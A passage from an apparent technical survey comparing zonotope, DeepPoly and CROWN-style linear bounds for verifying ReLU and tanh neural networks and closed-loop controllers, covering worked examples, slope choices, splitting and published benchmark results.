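which ranges over [−1, 3]. The true value is never negative, but the enclosure now spans zero, so the next ReLU is inexact as well and adds another error. At the end, x₁₀ cancels from the difference of the outputs just as it did in DeepPoly, and the lower bound is 0.25. The zonotope proves the property too, with a smaller margin.

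| Method | x₇ | x₁₁ − x₁₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | [0, 4] | [−1, 7] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | [0.25, 4] |
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |

DeepPoly's extra precision comes from letting the two lines that bound each ReLU have different slopes, not from back-substitution. Fast-Lin also substitutes backwards, but uses parallel lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that Fast-Lin and DeepZ use the same enclosure of the ReLU and give numerically identical bounds.

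The difference in slopes is also why zonotope analysis can work forwards while DeepPoly has to go back. With parallel lines, the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficient on a neuron's input and differ only in their constants. Zonotope analysis can therefore compute that coefficient once, represent the gap between the lines with a new noise symbol, and reuse the result for every later quantity. With two different slopes, the right line depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the expression being bounded. That sign can change from one expression to the next, so each new expression needs its own pass back to the inputs.

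For a single ReLU, DeepPoly's region never has a larger area than the zonotope's. The two areas are equal when the pre-activation interval is symmetric about zero, and DeepPoly's is close to half the zonotope's when the interval is very lopsided. But the smaller region doesn't always give the tighter final bound. In the earlier example with x in [−2, 2] and y = ReLU(x), the zonotope's lower bound was −1 for both y and y − x, although neither is ever negative. DeepPoly gets the range of y exactly right, but for y − x it gives

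y − x ≥ 0 − x ≥ −2,

which is looser than the zonotope's bound. The line y ≥ 0 contains no record that y grows with x, whereas the zonotope's lower line has slope 1/2. DeepPoly tends to do better when the property depends on an output being non-negative. Zonotopes can do better when a later step subtracts the neuron's output from something that rises with it, as happens when a control action counteracts the state. The survey *SoK* (2020) rates zonotopes as equally efficient and slightly less tight, which is fair as an average but can go the other way for a particular controller.

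A zonotope is a self-contained set that a tool can pass to the plant's equations, reduce, and compare with other sets. But checking whether a set lies inside a DeepPoly element requires solving a linear program, according to *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), which gives this as one reason for choosing zonotopes. Closed-loop verifiers often need such checks, for example to show that all currently reachable states lie within a set they have already analysed.

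### How much DeepPoly gained on ReLU networks

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin on image classifiers, using the first 100 test images and excluding any that the network misclassified. DeepPoly was the most precise and the fastest on the digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons. They compared it only with DeepZ on the other networks. For changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, DeepPoly proved 69 percent of the properties of a nine-layer network, compared with 46 percent for DeepZ, and 79 percent for a wider four-layer network, compared with 58 percent. It was up to four times faster on the first network and 2.5 times faster on the second. On three fully connected classifiers of small colour photographs, DeepPoly proved 65, 53 and 84 percent, compared with 42, 33 and 64 percent for DeepZ.

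Part of this gain builds up from layer to layer. A tighter bound on one neuron narrows the pre-activation intervals in later layers, so fewer of them span zero and the analysis handles more ReLUs exactly. Singh and colleagues counted the inexact ReLUs in two networks that classify digits, and DeepPoly always left fewer than DeepZ.

DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ was smaller on the convolutional networks trained with DiffAI. On the network with 34,688 hidden units, DeepPoly did about as well as DeepZ for changes of up to 0.1 and 0.2, and proved 43 percent of the properties for changes of up to 0.3, six points more than DeepZ. On a smaller DiffAI network, DeepZ proved slightly more for changes of up to 0.1, but at 0.12 it fell to 53 percent while DeepPoly still proved 70. The paper's statement that DeepPoly was always more precise on its benchmarks is therefore a little too strong. DeepPoly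 was also slower on these networks because zonotopes made better use of the many zero weights in convolutional layers. In one case, DeepPoly took 50 seconds per image and DeepZ took 5.

### CROWN and the verifiers that followed

Zhang and colleagues independently developed nearly the same scheme by generalising Fast-Lin. Their method, CROWN, also gives each neuron one lower and one upper line with separate slopes, and substitutes backwards to the inputs. For ReLU, it allows any lower line y ≥ ax with a between 0 and 1, but like DeepPoly it sets a to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. Both papers also cover tanh, for which CROWN uses tangent lines and DeepPoly uses a simpler rule without them.

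The experiments in the CROWN paper instead measured how large a change to an image the method could prove harmless. CROWN's limit was about 20 percent higher than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer digit classifier and 26 percent higher on a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs. On the digit classifier, CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, but less than four seconds per image.

Salman and colleagues describe the bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly as numerically identical. The one small exception is when the two candidate areas are equal, where DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 and CROWN's rule uses y ≥ x. This happens at x₅ and x₆ in the worked network. With CROWN's choice for both, the lower bound of x₇ becomes 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The interval of x₇ is then [−2, 3], so the area rule gives x₉ ≥ x₇, and the lower bound on the difference between the outputs falls to −1. The proof fails, although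 each ReLU's enclosure has the smallest area available under the rule. Using x₉ ≥ 0 for that neuron would restore the bound to 1.

Later versions of CROWN therefore optimise the slope. Li and colleagues explain that in the verifier α,β-CROWN, each inexact ReLU has a lower line y ≥ αx with an adjustable α. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can search for the values that give the tightest final bound and can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

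Li and colleagues also extend the backward pass from the controller to the whole closed loop. Sine and multiplication have linear bounds too, so the plant's equations can be further layers of the same calculation. For the pendulum with the controller T = −0.8 ReLU(θ + ω), the next angular velocity is

next ω = 0.68ω − 0.32θ + 0.1 sin θ.

Bounding sin θ below by a chord and above by the tangent at the interval's midpoint gives an enclosure about 0.2 percent wider than the true range, compared with 9 percent for the earlier zonotope. That zonotope used a plain interval for gravity. Bounding sin θ between parallel lines instead would have improved it almost as much, so the gain comes from bounding the plant more tightly rather than from the choice of domain.

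Both families of methods are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools that verify a network by itself, outside any control loop. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which Stony Brook researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with a mixture of zonotopes, optimised slopes and other techniques. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, came third, and CORA, which also uses them, came sixth.

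The same competition gives a rough idea of how much the linear bounds can prove by themselves. An entry called SuperSimple only searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN with fixed and with optimised slopes. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which also splits difficult problems into smaller ones. Splitting can't account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and solved instances in fewer of the benchmarks. The benchmark networks mostly use ReLU, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the same tools would do on tanh.

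## Why tanh gives loose bounds in both domains

Because tanh is curved, any pair of straight lines around its graph leaves a gap. On an interval that spans zero, DeepZ and DeepPoly both use lines whose slope is the smallest slope of tanh on that interval. This loosens the bounds only slightly when the interval is short, but when it is long, the lines are nearly flat and the enclosure is close to a box.

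### The DeepZ rule

Singh and colleagues enclose the graph of tanh between two parallel lines with slope λ, as they do for ReLU. For tanh, they also require the output to keep its exact range, [tanh l, tanh u].

This condition fixes where the lines go. A lower line with a slope of zero or more is lowest at x = l. If it were above tanh l there, the enclosure would be unsound, and if it were below, the output range would be too large. The lower line must therefore pass through the left end of the graph, and by the same argument the upper line passes through the right end:

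lower line: y = tanh l + λ(x − l)

upper line: y = tanh u + λ(x − u).

The vertical gap between them is tanh u − tanh l − λ(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows, so the best slope is the largest sound one. A lower line steeper than tanh′(l) would cut through the graph just to the right of l, and an upper line steeper than tanh′(u) would cut through it just to the left of u. This leaves

λ = min(tanh′(l), tanh′(u)).

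This slope is sound because the slope of tanh increases up to x = 0 and decreases after it, so on any interval it is smallest at one of the two ends. Tanh therefore rises at least as fast as the two lines throughout the interval. The lower line meets tanh at the left end and the upper line meets it at the right end, so tanh stays between them.

The error radius is half the gap,

μ = ½(tanh u − tanh l − λ(u − l)),

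and the affine form of the output is

y = λx + ½(tanh u + tanh l − λ(u + l)) + με_new.

(The DeepZ paper prints the formula for μ without the outer brackets. Taken literally, that version gives 0.302 on the interval [−1, 1], where a sound enclosure at this slope needs 0.342.)

On [−1, 1], tanh has slope 0.42 at both ends, and the zonotope rule gives y = 0.42x + 0.342ε_new. The largest value of y is 0.42 + 0.342 = 0.762, which is tanh 1. Unlike the zonotope rule for ReLU, the tanh rule never produces outputs outside the true range. If tanh is the last layer of a controller, the computed actions stay within tanh's limits.

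Singh and colleagues prove that the rule gives the smallest area among parallelograms with the exact output range. If the range doesn't have to be exact, a steeper slope can make the area much smaller. On [−2, 2], the rule uses tanh's smallest slope, 0.07, and has an error radius of 0.82. The chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph, has a slope of 0.48. Using that slope reduces the error radius to 0.28 but widens the output range from ±0.96 to ±1.25. *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the chord's slope for its tanh layers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses the smallest slope in its closed-loop verifier and describes it as the choice that minimises the error term, which is true only if the output range has to stay exact.

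### The DeepPoly rule

DeepPoly's tanh rule gives the two bounds different slopes only when the pre-activation interval lies on one side of zero. For positive inputs tanh is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, so the chord lies below the graph and can serve as the lower bound. For negative inputs it bends upwards, and the chord can serve as the upper bound. Singh and colleagues use the chord in these two cases. Every other bound is the line that DeepZ would draw:

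- if l > 0, the lower bound is the chord and the upper bound is DeepZ's upper line
- if u ≤ 0, the upper bound is the chord and the lower bound is DeepZ's lower line
- otherwise, both bounds are DeepZ's lines.

On [1, 2], for example, the DeepZ lines are 0.132 apart throughout. DeepPoly's bounds are also 0.132 apart at x = 1 but meet at x = 2. In general, the chord cuts DeepZ's parallelogram along its diagonal, so DeepPoly's region has exactly half the area.

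When a tanh neuron's input interval spans zero, DeepZ and DeepPoly use the same enclosure. DeepPoly gains precision on ReLU by giving the upper and lower bounds different slopes, but it loses that advantage here. If every tanh neuron in a network had such an interval, DeepZ and DeepPoly would return the same bounds apart from rounding, as DeepZ and Fast-Lin do on ReLU networks.

### How the loss depends on the width

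For the symmetric interval [−a, a], the output's half-width is tanh a. Of this, λa still depends on the input, and the rest is new error that is independent of the input. The new error makes up a fraction 1 − 2a/sinh(2a) of the half-width.

| Pre-activation interval | Slope λ | Output half-width | New error μ | Share of the half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 15% |
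| [−1, 1] | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 45% |
| [−2, 2] | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 85% |
| [−3, 3] | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 97% |

The zonotope rule for ReLU has a slope of 1/2 and an error radius of a/4 on the same intervals. The half-width of its output is 3a/4, so the new error makes up one third of the half-width for every a. For tanh, this share is below one third up to a of about 0.81 and above one third beyond that.

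At a = 3, the enclosure is almost a box. The output range is still exact, but the analysis has lost nearly all information about which inputs produce which outputs. This loosens the bounds when a later step combines the output with the input. An example is x − tanh x, a simplified version of a feedback controller subtracting a correction from the state. For x in [−3, 3], the true range is ±2.00, but the zonotope gives ±3.94, barely tighter than the ±4.00 from plain intervals. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], the true range is ±0.04, and the zonotope removes most of the dependency loss, giving ±0.18 compared with ±0.96 from intervals.

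The slope also falls almost to zero when only one end of the interval is saturated, because the rule takes the smaller of the two end slopes. On [−0.5, 3], the slope is 0.01 and the new error is 98 percent of the output's half-width, although tanh is steep over part of that interval. ReLU's enclosure, by contrast, becomes more precise as the interval becomes more lopsided, and on [−0.5, 3] the new error is only about an eighth of the half-width. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verification methods, calls DeepZ's enclosure comparatively coarse for this reason and notes that it saves computation, since the rule needs only the values and slopes at the two ends.

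These errors carry into the next layer, where they add up in absolute value because each neuron's new noise symbol is independent of the others. Suppose that a neuron takes input from 256 tanh neurons, the number in each of the docking controller's hidden layers, through made-up weights of 1/16 in absolute value. If all 256 pre-activation intervals are [−0.1, 0.1], the new errors add about 0.01 to the half-width of the next neuron's interval. At [−0.5, 0.5] they add 1.1, and at [−1, 1] they add 5.5, which puts the next neuron far into the range where the rule returns a box. With ReLU neurons, the errors would add 0.4, 2 and 4. The tanh errors are much smaller for the narrowest intervals but grow far more steeply over this range.

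### Where tanh does better than ReLU

The results are good on short intervals because any smooth curve looks nearly straight up close. For a tanh interval with half-width h and centre c, the error radius is approximately |tanh″(c)|h² and never more than 0.77h². At c = 0 the second derivative vanishes and the error is only about 2h³/3. A ReLU has a kink at zero that looks the same at every scale, so its error on an interval centred there is h/4 however short the interval is.

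| Half-width | Tanh around 0 | Tanh around 1 | ReLU around 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0052 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.00066 | 0.0062 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.000083 | 0.0016 | 0.0125 |

Halving the interval divides the error by two for ReLU, by about four for tanh on an interval around 1, and by eight for tanh on an interval around 0.

On very short intervals, DeepPoly's chord almost coincides with the graph of tanh, so a small rounding error in the chord's slope can make it cross the graph before the end of the interval. Singh and colleagues write that this often happens for small changes to the input. Their program detects such cases and returns the box [tanh l, tanh u] instead. This box is sound, but its error shrinks only in proportion to the interval's width.

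Saturation is less harmful than it may appear from the first table. On [2, 4], the slope is 0.001 and the new error makes up 92 percent of the output's half-width, so almost none of the enclosure's width depends on the input. But the output only ranges from 0.964 to 0.999, and the error radius is 0.016, about a twentieth of the error on the equally wide interval [−1, 1]. A saturated neuron barely responds to its input, so losing that dependence does little harm. The harmful intervals are those that contain both the steep part of tanh and a flat part.

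ReLU's rule is exact for an input interval of any width that lies entirely on one side of zero, while the tanh rule is exact only when the input is fixed. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ's running time on sigmoid and tanh networks hardly depended on the size of the allowed input change, because every neuron adds a noise symbol regardless.

The one-neuron pendulum controller from earlier, T = −tanh(θ + ω), is an example of a fairly harmless case. Its pre-activation interval, [1.0, 1.375], is short and doesn't span zero. The rule gives a slope of 0.226 and an error radius of 0.017, about 28 percent of the torque's half-width. With gravity again entering as a plain interval with the symbol ε₃, the next angular velocity is

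next ω = −0.140 − 0.008ε₁ + 0.091ε₂ + 0.004ε₃ + 0.007ε₄,

where ε₄ is the new symbol from the tanh neuron. The range is [−0.250, −0.030], about 16 percent wider than the true range of [−0.238, −0.049]. Intervals were 35 percent too wide for this controller, and the zonotope was 9 percent too wide for the ReLU controller. So tanh costs some precision here, but the zonotope still removes more than half of the excess width that intervals produce.

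### Results on image classifiers

The experiments for the two rules compare tanh with the sigmoid on image classifiers. The clearest difference in the DeepZ paper is on a convolutional network with 4,804 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 82 percent of the robustness properties for the sigmoid version and 33 percent for the tanh version.

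The paper's other results are less clear. On a fully connected digit classifier with 3,010 hidden units, DeepZ proved 74 percent of cases robust to changes of up to 0.03, for both sigmoid and tanh. Both versions had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, with alterations of the same maximum size. On a classifier of small colour photographs, DeepZ proved 82 percent for sigmoid and 46 percent for tanh. But the sigmoid network had trained against alterations of up to 0.0078 and the tanh network against alterations of up to 0.0313, so the difference could come from the training as easily as from the activation function.

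The DeepPoly paper also tests fully connected digit classifiers with 3,010 hidden units:

| Network | Largest change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| Tanh | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |

DeepZ's results on the sigmoid network begin to fall sharply at 0.02, whereas on the tanh network it proves almost nothing at 0.015. Tanh is harder for DeepZ in this pair of networks, but DeepPoly proves 94 percent of the properties of the same tanh network in less than half the time.

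The two methods' rules differ only on intervals that lie on one side of zero. If the two programs follow the published rules, the large difference in their results means that many of the tanh neurons must have had such intervals, at least in DeepPoly's analysis. As with ReLU, the gain then builds up from layer to layer. For this network and these small changes to the image, most of DeepZ's failures were due to its own enclosure, since a proof was possible for the same tanh network.

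Oddly, DeepZ does much worse here than in its own paper, where it proved 74 percent at twice the allowed change on a tanh network with the same number of layers and units. The two papers probably used differently trained weights. If so, a tanh network's training affects the result at least as much as the choice between tanh and the sigmoid.

Tanh may be harder than the sigmoid because its slope can be steeper. Meng and colleagues note that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, while the slope of tanh reaches 1. A sigmoid layer therefore shrinks every variation to a quarter or less before the next weights act on it, while a tanh layer can pass small variations on almost in full. The rule's error is also larger for tanh. On the pre-activation interval [−1, 1], the error radius is 0.342 for tanh and 0.034 for the sigmoid, and on [−2, 2] it is 0.823 for tanh and 0.171 for the sigmoid.

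However, this explanation assumes that the two networks have weights of similar size. Since tanh(z) = 2 sigmoid(2z) − 1, every tanh network has an equivalent sigmoid network, in which the weights between hidden layers are four times as large and those in the first and last layers are twice as large. DeepZ would return the same bounds for both versions, because stretching and shifting the activation's graph stretches and shifts the enclosing lines with it. Tanh is therefore not inherently harder to enclose than the sigmoid. The looseness of the bounds depends on how strongly the trained weights amplify variations from layer to layer, and neither paper reports this or the widths of the pre-activation intervals in its tanh networks.

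The unproved properties may also include false ones, and the share of false ones can differ between the sigmoid and tanh networks. None of these experiments compares tanh with ReLU under matched conditions, which is the comparison an engineer choosing an activation function for a controller would want.

### The claim as an argument

The complaint that tanh defeats tight bounds on controllers combines several statements, which need different kinds of evidence:

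1. The standard rules give the enclosing lines the smallest slope of tanh on the pre-activation interval.
2. Trained controllers produce wide pre-activation intervals that span zero.
3. On such intervals the smallest slope is close to zero, so the enclosure forgets how the output depends on the input.
4. In a feedback loop, forgetting this dependence is fatal to the proof.

DeepZ uses the smallest slope, as does DeepPoly when the interval spans zero. This is a design choice, since other slopes are also sound, but it can work better than a closer fit. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons whose inputs range over [−2, 2], where the property holds if a certain difference is always positive. With the smallest-slope lines, the lower bound on the difference is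 0.177, which proves the property. With steeper lines that fit the graph far more closely, the lower bound is −0.079 and the proof fails. The steeper lines enclose a smaller area but allow outputs outside the sigmoid's range, which matters more in this network.

Under the formula, the approximation loses its dependence on the input when the interval is wide, but this is only a problem if the interval includes the steep part of tanh.

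Whether trained controllers produce wide intervals around zero is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the initial set as well as the weights. In the pendulum benchmark, the angle and velocity have half-widths of 0.0875 and 0.1, so a first-layer neuron would need weights of more than 10 on both to reach a half-width of 2. With larger initial sets, ordinary weights are enough. Six variables that each range over ±0.4, as in the quadrotor benchmark, give a half-width of 2.4 with weights of 1. In deeper layers and at later control steps, the intervals also include errors from earlier in the analysis, so a wide interval there may be due more to the enclosure than to the controller.

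*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measures how enclosures of tanh layers widen for pre-activation half-widths from 0.5 to 6. The layers had 16 units with random weights, so the experiment shows how wide intervals affect a polynomial enclosure, but not how often they occur in trained controllers. The DeepPoly results on the digit classifier are indirect evidence that wide intervals around zero are not typical, but only for small changes to images.

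There is a good argument for the last statement, about feedback. An analysis that loses the link between states and actions has to allow for actions that push the system the wrong way. Keeping each neuron's exact output range doesn't restore that link. Xie and Alanwar note that verification tools often fall back on these ranges, which discards the correlations between neurons that a closed-loop analysis relies on. But whether the loss is "fatal" depends on what happens over many steps, including how strongly the plant itself amplifies or damps the errors.

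## Tighter straight-line bounds, splitting and their limits

DeepZ and DeepPoly bound tanh over a wide interval with nearly flat lines because their rules require the exact output range. A verifier that drops this requirement can use much steeper lines, which preserve more of how a neuron's output depends on its input.

### The tangent-line rule

CROWN, the verifier of Zhang, Weng and colleagues, takes this route when the pre-activation interval [l, u] spans zero. Its upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at a point d on the positive side. Its lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve on the negative side. For the upper line, d has to satisfy

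(tanh d − tanh l)/(d − l) = tanh′(d),

where the left side is the slope of the line and the right side is the slope of the curve at d. This equation has no simple solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. The search can stop a little beyond d without risk, because the tangent at any later point also stays above the graph. If d would lie beyond u, CROWN uses the chord as its upper line.

On [−3, 3], the upper line touches the curve at d = 0.97 and has a slope of 0.44. The lower line has the same slope because the interval is symmetric, so a zonotope can use this pair of lines too:

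y = 0.44x + 0.32ε_new.

The error radius is a third of DeepZ's, but the tangent lines allow outputs up to 1.64, although tanh never exceeds 1.

| Interval | Slope of the tangent lines | Their error radius | DeepZ's error radius | Largest output they allow | True largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.82 | 0.055 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
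| [−2, 2] | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| [−3, 3] | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.64 | 0.995 |

On a symmetric interval, no other pair of parallel lines has a smaller error radius than the rule's. The rule does worse on lopsided intervals. On [−0.5, 3], the upper line starts at the left end with a slope of 0.94 and reaches 2.84 at the right end, where tanh is just under 1.

### Two kinds of tightness

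An enclosure can be tight in its overall output range, containing no output the neuron can't produce, or in the band of outputs it allows for each input. DeepZ's lines give the exact output range, but when the interval is wide they allow a wide band of outputs for each input. The tangent lines do nearly the reverse.

For the simplified feedback expression x − tanh x with x in [−3, 3], the tangent lines give bounds of ±2.00, which is the true range, whereas DeepZ's lines gave ±3.94. The tangent-line bounds are exact here because x − tanh x is largest at x = 3, where the lower line meets the graph of tanh.

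More generally, suppose a later step computes tanh x − sx for some constant s. On [−3, 3], DeepZ's lines give the narrower result when s is below about 0.12, and the tangent lines do when s is larger. A feedback loop usually subtracts a correction from the state that caused it, which favours the tangent lines. If the specification only limits the size of the action, DeepZ's lines are better.

A verifier can partly combine the two by storing the interval [tanh l, tanh u] alongside the tangent lines. The interval gives the exact range when the verifier needs the neuron's output by itself. But when a later expression adds up many neurons, back-substitution uses only the lines and ignores the limits at ±1. A zonotope can't store the limits at all, because cutting it off at ±1 usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope.

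If the interval lies on one side of zero, CROWN uses the chord on one side of the graph and a tangent on the other. The tangent can touch the curve anywhere in the interval, and a zonotope can use the tangent parallel to the chord. For the one-neuron pendulum controller T = −tanh(θ + ω), using the parallel tangent reduces the neuron's error radius from 0.017 to 0.005. The enclosure of the next angular velocity is then just over 10 percent too wide, compared with 16 percent for DeepZ's rule and 9 percent for the similar ReLU controller. Most of the remaining excess width comes from treating gravity as a plain interval, so better lines remove nearly all of tanh's disadvantage in this small case.

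In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues also replace DeepZ's tanh rule in a zonotope analysis with one they describe as tighter. They verify recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at every time step and feed the result back in, much as a control loop does. Their verifier proved larger input changes harmless than the earlier tool POPQORN did, and was generally faster. But POPQORN isn't based on zonotopes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new tanh rule.

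To compare tanh with ReLU, Zhang, Weng and colleagues trained tanh networks to roughly the same accuracy as existing ReLU networks, then measured the largest change to every pixel that CROWN could prove harmless. For a three-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average was 0.026 for ReLU and 0.012 for tanh. For a six-layer classifier of colour photographs, it was 0.0011 for ReLU and 0.0006 for tanh. Even with tangent lines, the provable limit for tanh was about half that for ReLU, and the analysis took 20 to 30 percent longer. Some of this gap in the limits may reflect a real difference in robustness, since equally accurate networks are not always equally robust.

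### Why the best line for a neuron may not be best for the network

The two-neuron sigmoid example of Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in which flat lines proved a property and closer-fitting lines failed, is in fact a contest between these two rules. The closer lines were the tangent lines. The published bounds fit the expression

7 sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) − sigmoid(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that it is always positive. It is smallest when both inputs are −1. The first sigmoid then receives −2, at the end of its interval, and the second receives 0, in the middle.

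The flat lines meet the graph at the ends of the interval, and the tangent lines stay closest to it in the middle. The best combination therefore uses a flat lower line for the first sigmoid and a tangent upper line for the second. It gives a lower bound of 0.307, close to the true minimum of 0.334 and well above the 0.177 from flat lines alone. Neither rule can produce this combination, because each chooses lines using one neuron's pre-activation interval at a time, and both neurons have the same interval.

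Zhang, Wu and colleagues call an approximation network-wise tightest if no other choice of lines gives tighter bounds on the network's outputs. For one hidden layer, they find this approximation by gradient descent. With more layers, the lines in one layer determine the intervals in the next. This makes the search non-convex, so a gradient method may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

They also found a case in which the best lines can be chosen without a search. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and each input enters the first layer with weights of a single sign, every neuron reaches its smallest value at the same input. At that input, every neuron is at the lower end of its interval, so lines that are exact there are the best choice throughout the network. Their tool, NeWise, uses such lines and improves on DeepPoly's rule for some intervals that span zero. On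 [−0.5, 3], for example, NeWise's lower line is the chord, with a slope of 0.42, while DeepPoly's has a slope of 0.01.

The experiments on non-negative networks agree with the theorem. On all 22 sigmoid networks, NeWise proved that larger changes to the images were harmless than three other tools could. Its provable limits were up to 96 percent higher on average over the images. The abstract's figure of 251 percent comes from a tanh network and refers to the standard deviation of the limits across images, not their average.

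A controller with only non-negative weights would be unusual, so the results for mixed weights are more relevant. In those tests, NeWise did best on all 11 convolutional sigmoid networks. But on the nine fully connected ones, the type most controllers use, its limits were 5 to 12 percent smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet, tools that choose bounds enclosing a small area. All these rules need only a fixed amount of work per neuron, so switching between them adds almost no computation, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to predict which will work best on a mixed-weight network.

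### Searching for better slopes

A verifier can adjust the lines for each property instead of using a fixed rule. On [−3, 3], the upper line is sound if it is tangent to the curve at any point from d = 0.97 to the right end. The tangent at d = 0.97 is CROWN's line, the steepest of these, and the tangent at the right end is DeepZ's, the flattest.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive a formula for the height of the sigmoid's tangent line in terms of its slope. The same steps for tanh give an upper line with slope λ and height

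β = √(1 − λ) − λ arcosh(1/√λ)

at x = 0. Their method, α-sig, changes all the slopes in small steps that improve the final bound, and resets any slope that leaves its allowed range. α-CROWN, the slope-optimising version of CROWN, follows the same idea.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig and α-CROWN on random sigmoid networks with four hidden layers, running each method for 300 steps. In the experiment where all networks had similarly large weights, the bounds differed by little more than 1 percent once the layers had 50 or more neurons. With 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig took 10 seconds on average and α-CROWN took 83. With five neurons per layer, α-sig took 0.1 seconds and α-CROWN took 37.

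On small networks with smaller weights, α-CROWN's bounds were often much better, by up to 32 percent. α-sig started from plain interval bounds on each neuron's input, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. This matters for controllers, which are usually small, because good slopes are of limited use if the pre-activation intervals are too wide. If an interval is the whole real line, the only sound lines are flat and the enclosure is a box.

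König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, instead used a general-purpose tuning program to adjust two numbers that control how CROWN looks for its tangent points, trying 150 settings for every image. The bounds improved by 25 percent on average, but the total number of proofs rose only from 252 to 260 across the 16 combinations of network and image change they tested, with 100 images each.

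A proof needs a bound above zero, and most of the improved bounds were still far below it. On the tanh network, for changes of up to 0.0157 per pixel, the average bound rose from −44.5 to −33.7, but the number of proofs stayed at zero. For the smallest changes, the number of proofs rose from 15 to 16, the only tanh proof gained from the 150 trials per image. The version of CROWN used in these tests could optimise slopes for the sigmoid but not for tanh, so the tanh results start from a weaker baseline.

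### Splitting a neuron's interval

Splitting divides the problem into cases with narrower intervals, which allow tighter lines. The verifier picks a neuron and a point p inside its pre-activation interval [l, u], then analyzes the inputs that put the neuron in [l, p] separately from those that put it in [p, u]. If the property holds in both cases, it holds for the original problem. If either case remains unresolved, the verifier splits it again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

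A ReLU neuron needs only one split, at zero, after which it is linear on both sides. A tanh neuron never becomes exactly linear, but splitting its input range into a few pieces greatly reduces the error. On [−3, 3], the best parallel lines have an error radius of 0.32. One cut at zero reduces it to 0.22, and cuts at −1, 0 and 1 reduce it to less than 0.05 in every piece. The position of the cuts matters, since cutting the range into four equal pieces, at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, leaves an error radius of 0.09.

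Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, introduced GenBaB, which chooses these positions in advance. For many possible intervals, it finds the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the enclosing lines and stores the result in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest entry. Building the table takes negligible time compared with verification, and one table works for every property of the same network.

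GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Testing every candidate with a full back-substitution would take too long, so GenBaB uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound. It then splits the neuron with the largest estimated improvement and recomputes the bounds for both cases. Each calculation includes the new limit on the neuron's input, such as x ≤ p, as a constraint, so it can also exclude network inputs that violate that limit.

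The method works for tanh, the sigmoid, sine and products of variables. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of verified cases from 4 to 60 percent. Shi and colleagues report the largest gains for strongly curved functions like sine, so the improvement for tanh is likely to be smaller.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons split. Dividing ten tanh neurons into four pieces each produces 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, and a controller can have hundreds of such neurons. Branch and bound avoids most combinations by dropping each case as soon as it is proved, but it must keep the neuron bounds for every open case in memory. GenBaB processes many cases at once on a graphics processor and adjusts the number to the available memory. If cases remain open when time runs out, the result is "unknown".

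### The limit of bounding neurons one at a time

Better slopes can't remove all of the looseness, because some of it comes from enclosing each neuron separately in a convex region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Two identical tanh neurons that receive the same input x from [−3, 3] always have equal outputs. The graph of tanh contains the points (−3, −0.995) and (0.97, 0.75), so any convex region around it also contains the point between them at (0, 0.32). By symmetry, it contains (0, −0.32) too. Separate enclosures therefore allow the two outputs to differ by about 0.64 at x = 0.

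A verifier that bounds the neurons separately must therefore allow one output to be 0.32 while the other is −0.32. The tangent lines bound the difference by 0.65, and no other lines can give a tighter bound. DeepZ's lines give 1.93. A useful controller may well contain neurons that respond to similar combinations of the state, though it wouldn't contain two identical ones.

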